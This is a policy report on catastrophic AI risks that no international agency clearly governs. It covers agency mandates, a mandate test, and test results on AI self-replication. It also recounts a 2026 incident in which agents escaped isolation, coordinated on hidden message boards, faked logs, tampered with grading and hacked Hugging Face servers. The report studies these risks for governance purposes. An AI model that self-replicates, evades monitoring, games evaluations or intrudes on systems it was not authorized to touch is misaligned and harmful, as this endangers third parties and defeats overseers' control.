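# Catastrophic AI risks that no international agency is responsible for

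## International agencies, their mandates, and how a risk falls outside all of them

International organizations divide the world's technical problems by field. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air transport, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets them for shipping, and the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates work on public health. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) deals with communication networks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Governments created these bodies one at a time, each with its own treaty, members and budget. When a danger clearly belongs to one field, as an unsafe aircraft or an epidemic does, this arrangement at least settles which agency is responsible.

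Artificial intelligence is harder to assign to an agency by sector because a general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and draft political messages. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself towards a goal. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the capabilities that worry researchers most do not belong to any sector. AI systems might copy themselves to new computers and keep running without anyone's permission, escape human control, persuade very large numbers of people, or speed up AI research itself. Each of these could do damage in many sectors, including aviation, health and shipping. Whether any international body is responsible for them depends on what such bodies are allowed to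 do.

### Specialized agencies and their relatives

A specialized agency is an international organization that works in one field, has its own members, and is linked to the UN by an agreement. Article 57 of the UN Charter covers bodies that governments establish by treaty, with responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related matters. The United Nations lists fifteen, including the World Bank, the Universal Postal Union and UNESCO, the organization for education, science and culture. Each is separate from the UN, with its own head and budget, and is funded partly by members' dues and partly by voluntary contributions. The UN can consult them and make recommendations to them. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, governments coordinate the agencies' work through the Economic and Social Council, and the agencies' secretariats do so through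 the Chief Executives Board.

Like the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) each have a treaty, members and a narrow subject, but the UN classes them as "related organizations" rather than specialized agencies. IAEA inspectors verify that states keep their promises not to turn nuclear material into bombs, and the OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Both report to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council, which can order sanctions. An adverse finding by the IAEA therefore has a route to enforcement that one by the IMO lacks.

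The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) describes the powers of the six bodies below and the AI work of four of them. It omits the AI work of the other two, the IMO and the IAEA.

| Body | Subject | Strongest power | Example of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Civil aviation | Adopts standards that members must follow unless they formally notify a difference; audits members' safety oversight | Task force on AI in aviation security (2025) |
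| IMO | Shipping | Adopts standards and audits member states against them | Safety code for autonomous ships |
| WHO | Public health | Legally binding International Health Regulations | Guidance on the ethics and regulation of AI in health |
| ITU | Telecommunications and information technology | Radio Regulations, which bind members on the use of frequencies; its other standards are voluntary | More than 100 technical standards on AI by 2024 |
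| UNESCO | Education, science and culture | Conventions for states to ratify; recommendations on which members report every four years | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) |
| IAEA | Nuclear energy and materials | Inspects under binding agreements and can report violations to the Security Council | Studies of AI in nuclear science and power |

ICAO, the IMO and the WHO cannot enforce their own standards. They rely on national law, which often treats the standards as a minimum, and on their members' self-interest. United States authorities, for example, can bar a country's flights from American airspace if that country falls short of ICAO's rules. An agency without enforcement powers can therefore still have great influence, provided that powerful states want its standards followed.

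### The WHO and the legality of nuclear weapons

An agency has only the powers its members gave it and any lesser powers its tasks strictly require, and it cannot add to these by itself. A leading statement of this rule concerns nuclear weapons.

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court found by 11 votes to 3 that it could not give the requested opinion.

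A specialized agency may request an opinion only if the General Assembly has authorized it to, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. Nobody disputed the WHO's authorization, and the judges accepted that the question was legal despite its political side, but they found that it fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities. None of the 22 functions listed in the WHO's constitution, they found, mentions the legality of a hazardous activity or depends on it. The WHO could do its work without knowing whether a bombing was lawful, because people who are burned or irradiated need the same care either way.

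The WHO's members had a decent counterargument. They recalled in their resolution that no health service in the world could cope with even one nuclear explosion, so the only real treatment was prevention, which required clarity about the law. A WHO expert group had written much the same in 1987. The judges did not dispute the medical argument, but answered that the WHO may pursue prevention only through its listed functions. They also pointed out that the 1987 group had itself declined to outline the political steps that would remove the threat.

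The International Court of Justice based this on what it called the "principle of speciality". Unlike a state, which has general competence, an international organization has powers only as far as its purpose extends. The judges also argued from the design of the UN system, in which the UN has general powers, the specialized agencies have sectoral ones, and armaments and the use of force belong to the UN. (This may help to explain why the IAEA and the OPCW are not specialized agencies.) If an agency could take up the legality of a weapon just by showing that the weapon could affect its objectives, the notion of a specialized agency would mean very little. The World Health Assembly had passed the resolution by the required majority, but this did not settle the matter, because a procedurally correct vote can still exceed the organization's powers.

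The WHO may therefore address the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare to protect populations in case someone uses them, but it may not take up whether their use is lawful. A similar distinction, between the source of a risk and its effects, matters for AI. The judges allowed the WHO to address the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity", which is broad enough to include the health effects of AI. If an AI system caused mass injuries, the WHO could advise, coordinate and send help, but that does not mean it could set conditions on how a company trains such a system.

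The opinion, however, concerned only one agency's right to ask about legality. The judges did not hold that agencies may never address causes. The WHO's tobacco convention, which the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination cites as a success, addresses what leads to lung cancer, including smoking in public places and the sale of cigarettes to minors. But the WHO's constitution allows it to propose treaties on health matters, and states then negotiated and joined this one. States can extend an agency's authority from a risk's effects to its source through a new treaty or an amendment. Until they do, an agency whose mandate covers only the effects has a weak claim to authority over the source.

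*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each risk into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. In its example of AI-assisted weapons, the hazard is a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Health bodies deal with the consequence, and the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions prohibit making and using the agents they cover. The model exists before any agent is made, and its developer may have intended it only for medical research, since the same capability can serve both medicine and weapons.

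### Mandate gaps and the faults that resemble them

A mandate is the tasks and powers that member states have given an organization, in its founding treaty or by later decision. A mandate gap exists when states have given no international body both the task and the power to deal with the source of a risk, even if some bodies deal with its effects. Several other failings also result in little action, but they call for different remedies.

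A body may have a mandate to address a risk but lack the means to carry it out. The Biological Weapons Convention clearly covers the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first issued in 2019, reports that the convention has a support unit of three people, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has around 500 staff and a budget of about €70 million a year. More money alone would not solve the problem, because the convention also has no system of inspections or other checks to verify that states comply. Attempts to negotiate one failed in the early 2000s. A milder example, from AI, is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose Secretary-General told its council in 2026 that it had requested additional funding for its AI activities (ITU, *Report on PP Resolution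 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*).

Sometimes a mandate exists but member states prevent its use. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows its parties to add protocols on new kinds of weapons. They added one on blinding lasers, and could add one on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Talks had produced nothing when Rhodes and Kemp made their survey, and they attributed this to the great powers' lack of interest. A wider mandate would change little in this case, because the same states would decide whether to use it.

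Other subjects have the opposite problem, because several agencies cover them. The WHO issues guidance on AI in health, and the ITU writes technical standards for it with the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization. In cybersecurity, the ITU helps states build technical defences, the UN's drugs and crime office handles cybercrime, its human rights office looks at abuses, and its disarmament office deals with the conduct of states. These agencies may duplicate one another's work or fail to handle cases at the boundaries between their mandates, but they are still responsible for the subject.

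Rhodes and Kemp describe a UN committee on outer space, with 92 member states at the time, at the centre of networks of scientists and space agencies that look for dangerous asteroids, issue warnings and study how to deflect them. This covers the source of the risk fairly well, but preparation for an actual impact is weaker and falls to general disaster relief. The pattern is reversed for general-purpose AI, where many organizations could respond to the damage but it is much harder to find one in charge of the AI itself.

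UNESCO is hard to classify under this definition because it covers part of the task but has little power to carry it out. Its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted in 2021, applies to the whole life of an AI system, from research and design to termination, so it includes development, where the risk starts. But the Recommendation is not binding. Members only report every four years on what they have done about it, and UNESCO cannot require a developer to disclose a dangerous capability or to stop work.

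The UN's general powers only partly fill this gap. The Security Council may act against whatever it judges to be a threat to international peace, and could in principle respond to an AI system that had escaped control. But it has no standing task of monitoring frontier developers and no inspectors who do so, so it might not learn of the danger in time. Any of its five permanent members can also veto a resolution.

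### The mandate test, tried on an aircraft

The mandate test uses four questions to tell these situations apart. Does any body's mandate cover the source of the risk? Can that body get the information it needs? Can it set rules or act? Does it have the staff and money? If the answer to the first question is no, the risk falls into the plainest kind of mandate gap. A body whose mandate covers the source but that lacks the powers in the second or third question has only a partial mandate. One that lacks only staff or money has a full mandate but too few resources.

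Suppose an AI component in an airliner's control software misreads its sensors in certain weather. This clearly falls within ICAO's mandate, because states created ICAO to keep civil aircraft safe, whether the fault is in a hinge or a neural network. By 2024, ICAO had told the Chief Executives Board's researchers that it was already considering how its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, applies to the safety of AI.

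ICAO also has access to information, though mostly at second hand. National authorities certify aircraft and investigate accidents, and ICAO audits their performance on site and remotely. This system depends on states accepting the audits, and in October 2025 ICAO reported that its Assembly had urged members to accept them as scheduled. Outside aviation, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination found only voluntary efforts to monitor AI incidents.

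ICAO's Council can also adopt standards by a two-thirds majority, and members must comply or give notice that they differ. Manufacturers and airlines have no vote. An aircraft may not fly until it meets the safety criteria, so regulators can refuse approval before it flies. Developers of AI models face no comparable check at the international level.

ICAO mostly has the staff and money it needs, with 193 member states and long-established audit programmes, but its expertise in AI is newer. The task force that its Assembly endorsed in 2025 is to work on certification frameworks and methods for evaluating AI performance. However, the task force covers aviation security (protection against attack and unlawful interference), while a faulty sensor reading is a matter of safety. ICAO's updated air navigation plan also includes approaches to AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. If ICAO has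 a weakness here, it is a shortage of AI specialists, which members could fix within its present mandate.

If the faulty component were instead a general-purpose model that also runs in hospitals, ports and power stations, ICAO's members could still protect air passengers by keeping it out of cockpits. But ICAO would have no authority over the company that trained the model and could not make it fix the flaw.

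### How large a catastrophe is

Published definitions of "catastrophic" differ widely. Rhodes and Kemp define a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly kill 10% or more of the world's population (more than 800 million people today). Chin's threshold is widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. If "several million" means five million, the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 150. The covid-19 pandemic, to which the WHO attributes nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, is a catastrophe by Chin's definition but is far below Rhodes and Kemp's threshold.

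Both works reserve a separate term, existential risk, for the worst cases. Rhodes and Kemp define these as human extinction or a drastic and permanent curtailment of progress, and Chin defines them as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Chin's lower threshold suits a study of mandates better, so "catastrophic" has that meaning below. Institutions exist to act before the toll reaches hundreds of millions, and a body whose mandate covered only events that killed more than 10% of humanity would be of little use. Chin's inclusion of severe disruption to social and political order also matters, because an AI system that people could no longer shut down, or a campaign of persuasion that corrupted elections in many countries, might do lasting harm with few deaths or none. The drawback is that people will disagree about when a disruption has become severe, whereas deaths can at least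 in principle be counted. Adopting the lower threshold also doesn't show that any particular AI capability could reach it, which would take evidence about that capability.

### What the UN system found when it surveyed itself

The 2024 white paper is a broad official inventory of the UN system's work on AI. Senior UN committees asked for it in October 2023, and an inter-agency working group led by the ITU and UNESCO wrote it. The group surveyed 57 UN entities, received 44 responses and interviewed ten of the respondents. ICAO, the WHO, the ITU, UNESCO and the IAEA responded, but the IMO is not listed among the respondents. The survey identified more than 50 treaties, standards, guidelines and other instruments that deal with AI or might apply to it.

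Most survey respondents placed data bias, discrimination and a deepening digital divide among the top three AI risks for the UN system to address, followed by AI-generated misinformation, rapid deployment without adequate guardrails, and cybersecurity. Bodies with sectoral duties could be expected to answer this way, and they may well be right about their own fields. But their focus on those fields makes the survey a poor guide to risks that fall outside all of them.

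An annex then describes ten risks: the difficulty of writing rules for general-purpose models; the opacity of AI systems; the wide dispersal of models; problems carried over from data, copyright and cybersecurity; the divide between countries that have AI and those that do not; principles without enforcement; the power of private companies; the exclusion of poorer countries and disadvantaged groups; the effects on work; and the environmental footprint. The annex omits AI systems that copy themselves. The nearest entry covers models, some small enough to run on a laptop, that are so widely dispersed that nobody can track every copy, but the risk it describes is that malicious people will get hold of them. The annex also omits loss of human control, although the entry on opacity calls for human oversight. The entry on work covers lost jobs and fading skills but not the automation of AI research.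 The annex does touch on persuasion, mentioning automated accounts that spread misinformation.

The list of instruments shows much the same pattern. A UN code of conduct on information integrity, then still in preparation, and UNESCO's guidelines for the governance of digital platforms are at least related to persuasion. The UN's disarmament office listed the Biological Weapons Convention because AI could lower the barriers to making biological weapons. The ITU's examples concern telecommunications, smart cities and network management. Nothing on the list is specifically about self-copying systems, loss of control or the automation of AI research. UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest, with its general principles on human determination and its coverage of research.

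This absence suggests a gap but does not prove one. The working group described its risk list as incomplete and its list of instruments as illustrative, and it said it had not done a legal analysis, so an instrument could cover one of these capabilities without naming it. The group did see that something was missing, and the full text of its recommendations calls for further deliberation on whether the UN system can play a role in "existential AI risks" and in complex AI-driven attacks on state assets. The summary at the front of the document omits this.

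Five years earlier, Rhodes and Kemp had called the development of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, "ungoverned" and judged it the most neglected area of international AI law. They found that several bodies had some relevance to AI but no direct mandate over it, and that no central body had the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. They described the ITU as an active convener that regulated only telecommunications. They wrote that lawyers could argue its mandate covers many AI systems, but that states seemed unlikely to accept this.

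The ITU's AI work has grown a good deal. Its AI for Good summit and a companion forum drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries in July 2026, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). That November, 179 member states agreed on priorities that include AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). The Secretary-General's report to the council groups the organization's AI activities under solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. Standards could eventually affect how developers build their models, though companies could ignore them unless national law required compliance. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the November conference agreed to advance AI standards, and that the closing announcement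 did not settle the much older question of the ITU's role in governing the internet.

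## AI systems that copy themselves and keep running without permission

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computing resources, copies itself to them and continues to run without anyone's permission. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), such a system must copy the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), the application code around the model, and the software environment in which both run. Companies routinely run many copies of a model to serve their customers, but copies are dangerous when nobody authorized them and nobody can readily switch them off.

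A computer worm also spreads from machine to machine without human help, but it is normally a fixed program that can exploit only the weaknesses its author built it to use. A replicating AI agent could work out how to run on an unfamiliar machine. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the developer Anthropic, found that a fairly small model could get an AI model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware tested. An AI agent can also write an ordinary worm. SecurityWeek describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents, working on the same software with conflicting goals, attacked one another with malware that copied itself but did not copy the model.

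Self-replication differs from model theft, in which the thieves decide where the weights go and whether to run them. It also differs from individual unauthorized acts, such as the break-ins Anthropic investigated in 2026, which Claude models carried out during cybersecurity tests. An operator can end such acts by stopping the agent, but after a model has successfully replicated, stopping the original leaves the copies running.

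An agent could instead copy only its instructions and memory files and keep calling a commercial model over the internet. This is much easier than copying the model's weights as well, but it leaves the agent dependent on the company that runs the model. That company can cut the agent off if it can tell the agent's requests from those of ordinary customers.

### What replication requires

To copy itself and keep running without permission, an AI system needs to get money or computers, get a copy of the model, run that copy on another machine, and keep it running when people or automatic processes try to remove it. A closed model's weights sit on its developer's servers, so a copy has to get past the company's security. An open-weight model can download itself, because its developer has made the weights public. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues,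 2026) describes experiments for Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which some agents did roughly this. Without being prompted to, they fetched the model from a public library rather than from the machine they were on.

Publishing a model's weights also lets users train the model further to remove the safety training that might have made it refuse.

A system that can replicate will not necessarily try to. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. But models have tried in tests that put them under pressure. Air and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and a demanding job to keep running. The Shanghai laboratory has since built a test in which an automatic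 process periodically shuts down the services that an agent is running. Even a model with no tendency to replicate could do so if a criminal instructed it to.

### What the tests have found

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) is the usual baseline. Its 20 families of tasks test simplified versions of the separate skills a model needs to copy itself. In one task a model must pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it must buy computing time from a cloud provider. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, where the score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

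The institute's trends report tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. RepliBench scores each skill separately, so its results provide little evidence about whether a model could complete the whole sequence. If replication took four steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts.

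Air and colleagues tested most of the sequence in a single task. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
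|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight Qwen model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which it copied the Qwen model, not itself. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and its success rate across all 82 was 15%.

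Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in every run, but it almost never got a copy working. Later Claude models improved mostly at moving and starting the copy, the steps where the AI Security Institute had found models weakest in 2025.

In another test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then to Finland and then to India, with each copy attacking the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened until the researchers stopped it.

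In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman studied whether AI models could spread to cheap household devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the individual numbers in the weights) could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. In five trials, it tried to spread a model with 8 billion parameters to eight emulated devices. It reached all eight in four trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

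All these targets were much easier to attack than real ones. Air and colleagues' targets each had a single weakness and none of the usual defences, and the prompt told the agent where to find them. They also had the expensive processors that the models need, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test how hard this is at scale. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports similar caveats from the Anthropic study. The emulated devices had an unprotected entry point, so the results are an upper bound, and the study's researchers write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

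The fourth ability, persistence, is the least tested. A three-hour trial cannot show whether a copy would survive a month of bills, software updates and suspicious administrators. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It treats RepliBench as weak evidence against the capability and another test as weak evidence for it, and finds that neither showed sustained replication past realistic obstacles. Both tests date from 2025, and the successes of 2026 make the review's caution about component skills look somewhat dated, though its point about realistic obstacles still stands.

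Developers have meanwhile loosened their safety policies on autonomous replication. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had dropped it from those thresholds by 2026, Air and colleagues report. OpenAI now treats it as a subject of research rather than a reason to delay a release. Both companies may continue to test for it in the system cards that accompany new models, but a high score alone would not require them to act under these policies.

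### Whether a copy could pay its way

Suppose a copy costs $50 a day to run, earns $60, and needs $500 to start another. It saves $10 a day, so it can start a second copy after 50 days. If every copy does equally well, there are four after 100 days and 128 after 350. A copy that earns only $40 loses $10 a day and stops running when its reserves are gone. The interval between copies is the start-up cost divided by the daily surplus, which makes growth very sensitive to earnings. At $70 a day, the interval falls to 25 days, and there are 16,384 copies after 350 days instead of 128.

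The assumed cost is about right for a small model. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the single processor that ran Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A larger Qwen model needed two better processors, at $120 to $192 a day. Earnings are far harder to estimate. RepliBench includes simplified tasks for getting money, but passing one of them once doesn't show that a model could earn a steady income.

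Competition would slow growth, because copies that all sell the same service or run the same fraud each earn less as their number rises. Growth stops when earnings per copy fall from $60 to $50. Defenders can also remove copies. In the first example, the population shrinks if they shut down more than half of it every 50 days, or about 1.4% a day. If each copy earned $70, they would need to shut down about 2.7% a day. Defenders can therefore contain the population without finding every copy, but they would have to find them all to eradicate it.

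A copy on a hijacked computer needs no rented hardware, and its growth depends on how many vulnerable machines it can find. Zhou and Freeman linked 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a model of 26 billion parameters across them at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. According to 华尔街见闻, they calculated that 2 million hijacked devices, about as many as a real criminal network had at its peak, could run some 133,000 such copies. Together, these copies would have only the computing power of about 40 H100 processors. Each copy of the larger Qwen model used two H100s. Renting 40 would cost between $2,400 and $3,840 a day at the prices Air and colleagues give. The 133,000 copies would be very hard to remove, but they could not do much work.

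### Spread or containment

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, made an influential case that AI agents could spread on their own. It treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. It concluded that authorities probably could not practically shut down hidden clusters of such agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. Still, METR gave a dedicated test threshold for replication a lower priority than measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt. These positions are compatible because an agent that can survive unaided while defenders try to stop it probably has general abilities that other tests would detect.

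Sceptics argue that the size of AI models makes self-copying difficult. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that the resources needed rule it out for the most powerful models. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would also attract attention. Air and colleagues concede that detection is possible in principle, but reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. This comparison somewhat overstates the replicator's advantage, because it must also find a suitable target each time.

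The sceptics are more convincing about the largest models, which need scarce machines that somebody is usually paying for and watching. Their argument is weaker for small models. Household devices are plentiful and poorly secured, and Zhou and Freeman note that a replicator running on them would have no central point to shut off, although it might take days to double. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how capable a model can become while still fitting on hardware that nobody watches. Under Chin's definition, whether many copies amounted to a catastrophe would depend on what they did and whether anyone could stop them.

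### The mandate test

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, are the closest international law comes to covering self-replicating AI. Both oblige states to punish people who intentionally break into computer systems or interfere with them. This covers a criminal who releases a replicating agent, but not an agent's escape from a badly configured test, because no person intended the break-in. The Budapest Convention makes companies liable only for offences that people commit for the company's benefit. A copy that rents its own server and doesn't break into anything may not involve the treaties' main offences.

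The lack of an offender matters less at the start of an investigation, because police seldom know who is behind an intrusion when they open a case. Under the Budapest Convention, they can ask other member countries to preserve and seize data while they investigate a suspected crime. Getting help becomes harder if they later find that there was no crime, because the duty to help applies to criminal investigations and evidence.

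*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each agent and every copy it makes, so that someone is responsible for them. The legal person behind an agent could then be liable for its unregistered copies, and registered agents could be required to report any unregistered copies they detect. This might work for companies that lose track of their own agents. It is less useful against an open-weight model downloaded by an anonymous person, because that model was not copied from a registered agent.

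INTERPOL links the police forces of 196 countries, but its constitution limits it to helping criminal police assist each other and to suppressing ordinary crime. It can pass on information and coordinate operations, but it cannot seize a server. Like national police, it also has no offender to pursue if no person directed the AI system to copy itself.

Computer emergency response teams, which help organizations deal with cyberattacks, respond to an incident whether or not there is an offender, so they would probably be the first to handle a replicating agent. But they are mostly national or private, and their worldwide association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, shares information but cannot give orders. The teams also deal with the infected machine, not with the developer who trained the model or published its weights.

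The ITU helps countries set up such teams. Its constitution reserves for member states the right to cut off communications that endanger a state's security.

No body's mandate clearly covers the source of the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before anything goes wrong, but international bodies would mostly learn of a replicating system from its victims. None of these bodies can order a shutdown. More staff would help the response teams find copies sooner, but would not give them that power.

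### Shutting down copies in several countries at once

The four machines in the chain that Air and colleagues ran belonged to three hosting companies and were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The companies could have switched them off within minutes of learning what was running, and their contracts would probably have allowed it. If a company had refused, the authorities of the country concerned would have had to compel it under national law. India has not joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, so requests to its police would have gone through other channels.

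States have cooperated in this way before. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries, coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a large network of infected computers. German police then used those servers to send the infected machines an update that removed the malware. The operation took long preparation and relied on central servers, which a self-contained AI copy does not need. Investigators would have to find the copies one by one, and if even one country failed to act, a copy left running there could replicate again. For copies on television boxes, investigators would have to go through internet providers and owners who don't know anything is wrong, because there would be no hosting company to contact.

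## Loss of human control over general-purpose agents

An AI agent can escape people's control without copying itself anywhere. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers from OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time, but for more than a week its staff did not know what the agents were doing.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for cases where people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. This includes systems that resist shutdown and agents that anyone could stop but nobody is monitoring. The UN General Assembly established the panel, a group of 40 experts, in 2025.

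### Degrees of loss

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by the safety organization Apollo Research in 2025, grades cases by the severity and duration of the harm. In the mildest grade, deviation, a system does something its operators did not intend, but the harm is limited and the operators can correct it. In a bounded loss of control, the harm is severe, but people can still regain control, perhaps with great difficulty. In a strict loss of control, people never regain control.

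*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a case from December 2025 that fits the mildest grade. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business had a routine bug to fix, but it deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, causing a 13-hour outage. No publicly known incident has reached either of the higher grades. If one did, responders would have trouble telling which grade it was, because they could not yet know whether they would regain control, and they would have to choose emergency measures without knowing.

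Ordinary malfunctions, misuse and deliberate handovers can all resemble loss of control. A malfunctioning system fails at its task, as when airliner software misreads its sensors, but it doesn't try to get around the people correcting it. In misuse, the danger comes from the person whose instructions the system follows. In a deliberate handover, people choose to leave decisions to an AI system and can take them back. Handovers can also happen by accident. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners and found that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This could lead to loss of control even if no agent tries to evade human oversight.

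Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, says people could lose control of an AI system if three conditions occur together: the system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that its developers and users did not intend; it is capable enough to pursue that goal; and its environment allows it to do so. On this account, removing any one condition should be enough to prevent the loss of control. Bengio said that all three occurred together in the summer of 2026, in a real system rather than a laboratory.

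### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many training tasks ran on isolated virtual computers, where the agents had no internet access and no permitted way to communicate with one another. But they could fetch software from an internal package server that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note on this server on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet through the server. Agents also came to use it as a message board to share such discoveries.

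An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. By early July, agents had gained administrator rights on the server, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. The security team fixed a known vulnerability, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests.

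One of these tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. It includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and others on an internal research model that caused most of what followed.

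That evening, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there came from the 198 that no model had solved.

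The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret string for any task. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and assumed, in their written reasoning, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI's version did not check this, so nothing the agents did from then on, including the attack on Hugging Face, gained them points.

Much of the work on the board went into making the cheating look legitimate. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, which others divided up and passed on. Agents tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they had to attack, alter the logs of their own actions, and tamper with the grading. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help other agents, sometimes after "recruiter" agents had pressed them to.

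On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers leak data, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. By that afternoon they could run their own commands on the servers, and by Sunday they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

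Some agents declined. A few took destructive action to stop the others from moving private data. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was unauthorized and paused, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

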